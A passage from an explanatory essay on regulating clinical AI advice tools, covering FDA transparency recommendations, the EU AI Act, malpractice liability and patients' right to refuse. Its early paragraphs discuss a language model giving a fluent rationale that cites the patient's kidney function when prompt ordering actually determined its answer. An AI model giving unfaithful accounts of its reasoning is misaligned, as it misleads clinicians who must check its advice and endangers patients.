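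The FDA's recommendations apply even if the software is complex or the company considers its workings secret. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because doctors cannot tell which information it uses, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which key variables influenced its recommendations. In another example, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of studies. It fails because doctors cannot read the full studies or see which ones best match their patient.

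Whether a fluent but unfaithful rationale would meet the requirement depends on what "basis" means. It could mean the factors that produced the recommendation or the evidence that justifies it. In Penda's old decision trees these were the same, because the written rule both produced the recommendation and justified it. They can differ in a language model. In the bladder infection example, the rationale cited the woman's kidney function, but the order of drugs in the clinic's prompt had determined the answer.

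If the basis is what produced the recommendation, that rationale should fail because it names the wrong variable. But the FDA doesn't recommend an ablation test, or anything like one, that would expose the problem. Its recommendations mention usability testing, which can show whether clinicians understand an explanation, but a false explanation may be easy to understand. A company that considers its product exempt also doesn't have to submit it for review before selling it.

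If "basis" means the evidence that justifies the recommendation, the same rationale could meet the requirement. The doctor can confirm the kidney result in the record, look up nitrofurantoin in a guideline and reach her own decision. This reading fits the law's stated purpose better, because she no longer relies primarily on the model. However, it protects the patient only from mistakes in what the model wrote, not from omissions, such as an allergy the patient has.

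Cited sources would help a clinician more than an unsupported rationale, but checking 20 references at two minutes each would take 40 minutes. Sources can also mislead, and they misled some of the physicians who answered questions about skin disease.

Published validation takes no time at the bedside, so it is the better safeguard in an emergency. It also provides the accuracy figure that a clinician needs to decide how much evidence would justify an override. But it covers only the questions, patients and model version that the developers tested.

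A simpler disclosure, that the model had received no allergy record, might have led the doctor to look for one and catch the allergy. The software can detect a missing record by checking the input, without relying on the model's account of its reasoning. The FDA already recommends flagging missing information, and for tools that read the patient's chart, these flags may be more useful than a longer explanation.

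The FDA is considering a larger role for testing. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is neither draft nor final guidance. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency is considering a "competency-based approach" partly inspired by how hospitals and licensing bodies assess doctors. This approach suits a tool without a fixed task better than approval for one narrow use, but it would have the same weaknesses as exam scores if it relied mainly on exam questions.

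### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems. Three of its articles matter most here:

- Article 13 requires companies to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks.
- Article 14 requires a design that allows effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output.
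- Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

Medical systems can become high-risk by two routes, which have different start dates:

| Route | Medical examples | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, a list of sensitive uses | Emergency patient triage, eligibility for public healthcare | December 2, 2027 |
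| Annex I, a list of product laws | Medical devices that need an outside body's assessment, including most software that informs treatment | August 2, 2028 |

These dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the EU adopted in July to postpone the original ones, partly because there were too few technical standards for companies to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

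A general-purpose chatbot normally falls outside both routes if its maker does not offer it for a medical purpose, even when a doctor asks it about a patient. Systems on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as a significant change, so suppliers may have a reason to delay an upgrade.

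The requirements for medical devices may change before they take effect. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, must specify by August 2027 where product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14, need not apply in full. It has also proposed amending the list of product laws as part of revising the medical device rules (European Commission, 2025).

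Ankolekar (2026) writes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that the Act gives patients a legal basis to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, but Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. A patient sent home by an emergency triage system might be able to use Article 86, but the woman with the bladder infection could not use it to question an ordinary prescribing tool.

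European data protection law gives the clinician little more. Its Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a clinician normally makes the final decision about treatment. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight that protects patients also weakens their claim to an explanation. Patients are even less protected if the clinician has just accepted the model's answer, because her explanation may only repeat it.

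### Who answers for the harm?

In American malpractice law, an injured patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this caused the injury. Following a model is not a defence in itself, and overriding one is not in itself negligent. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through the combinations in JAMA in 2019. In simplified form, this is the doctor's position if the patient comes to harm:

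| Model recommends | Doctor follows | Doctor overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Usually protected | At risk |
| Unusual care | At risk | Usually protected if she gives standard care |

The safest course for the doctor is therefore to give standard care whatever the model recommends. This incentive protects patients from strange advice, but it also discourages doctors from following unusual advice that is correct. The standard of care can also change if most doctors come to rely on such tools, and a court may then ask why one of them ignored a warning.

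Jurors may not follow the lawyers' reasoning exactly. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting a model's advice to give standard care. They were not similarly lenient when the doctor rejected advice to give unusual care and gave standard care instead. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so these results are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a doctor who overrides a model should record which fact led her to do so.

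Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that American healthcare provider groups have lobbied the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is strong for defects in the model, which a doctor cannot test for while treating patients. It is weaker when the doctor had a decisive fact, such as an allergy, that the model never received.

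Under the FDA's exemption, a product can avoid regulation because clinicians are able to review its advice independently. If the advice then harms a patient, the company can argue that the clinician should have caught the mistake. That argument would be fair if she had the time and information to catch it, but much less fair if she had only a persuasive rationale.

In Europe, a revised product liability directive is due to cover products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective tool can seek compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The patient must still show a defect, though courts may presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A single wrong recommendation may not be enough to show a defect, because even a good model makes some mistakes.

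### What patients should know and may refuse

A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. A 2024 California law requires a notice on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them.

In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) argue for fuller disclosure, in which clinicians explain whether they use a language model, what it does, whether patient information leaves the institution, how much a person reviews the output, and what remains uncertain. A patient told only "we use AI" can't know whether the model was used to edit notes or to choose a drug.

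They do not think patients have an absolute right to control which thinking aids a doctor uses. They compare a language model to a trainee who takes part in the patient's care, and distinguish two requests. A patient can have a strong claim when she asks the doctor not to send her records to an outside company, because she wants to prevent an unwanted use of her information. The hospital may reasonably decline a request to maintain a separate service without AI, since that would require extra staff, time and equipment.

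Refusal can also be a rational response to weak evidence. If a model's developers have not tested it on people who share the patient's language or background, nobody knows how accurate it is for her. Temsah and colleagues want hospitals to disclose what they know about performance in different groups and to make sure that refusing does not lead to worse treatment.

When a patient objects, the clinician is advised to find out exactly what worries her, identify the uses that staff can safely avoid, explain the alternatives and any delay, and record what they agree. This is ethical advice, not a statement of the law, and it leaves each hospital to decide what is reasonable.

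For the woman with the bladder infection, the request may be easy to meet. If her doctor normally types questions into a separate website, the doctor can consult a printed guideline instead. The request is harder to meet in a clinic with software like AI Consult, which sends the record to a model automatically. Unless the clinic can switch that off for one patient, her doctor can promise to ignore the advice but not to keep her information from the model.
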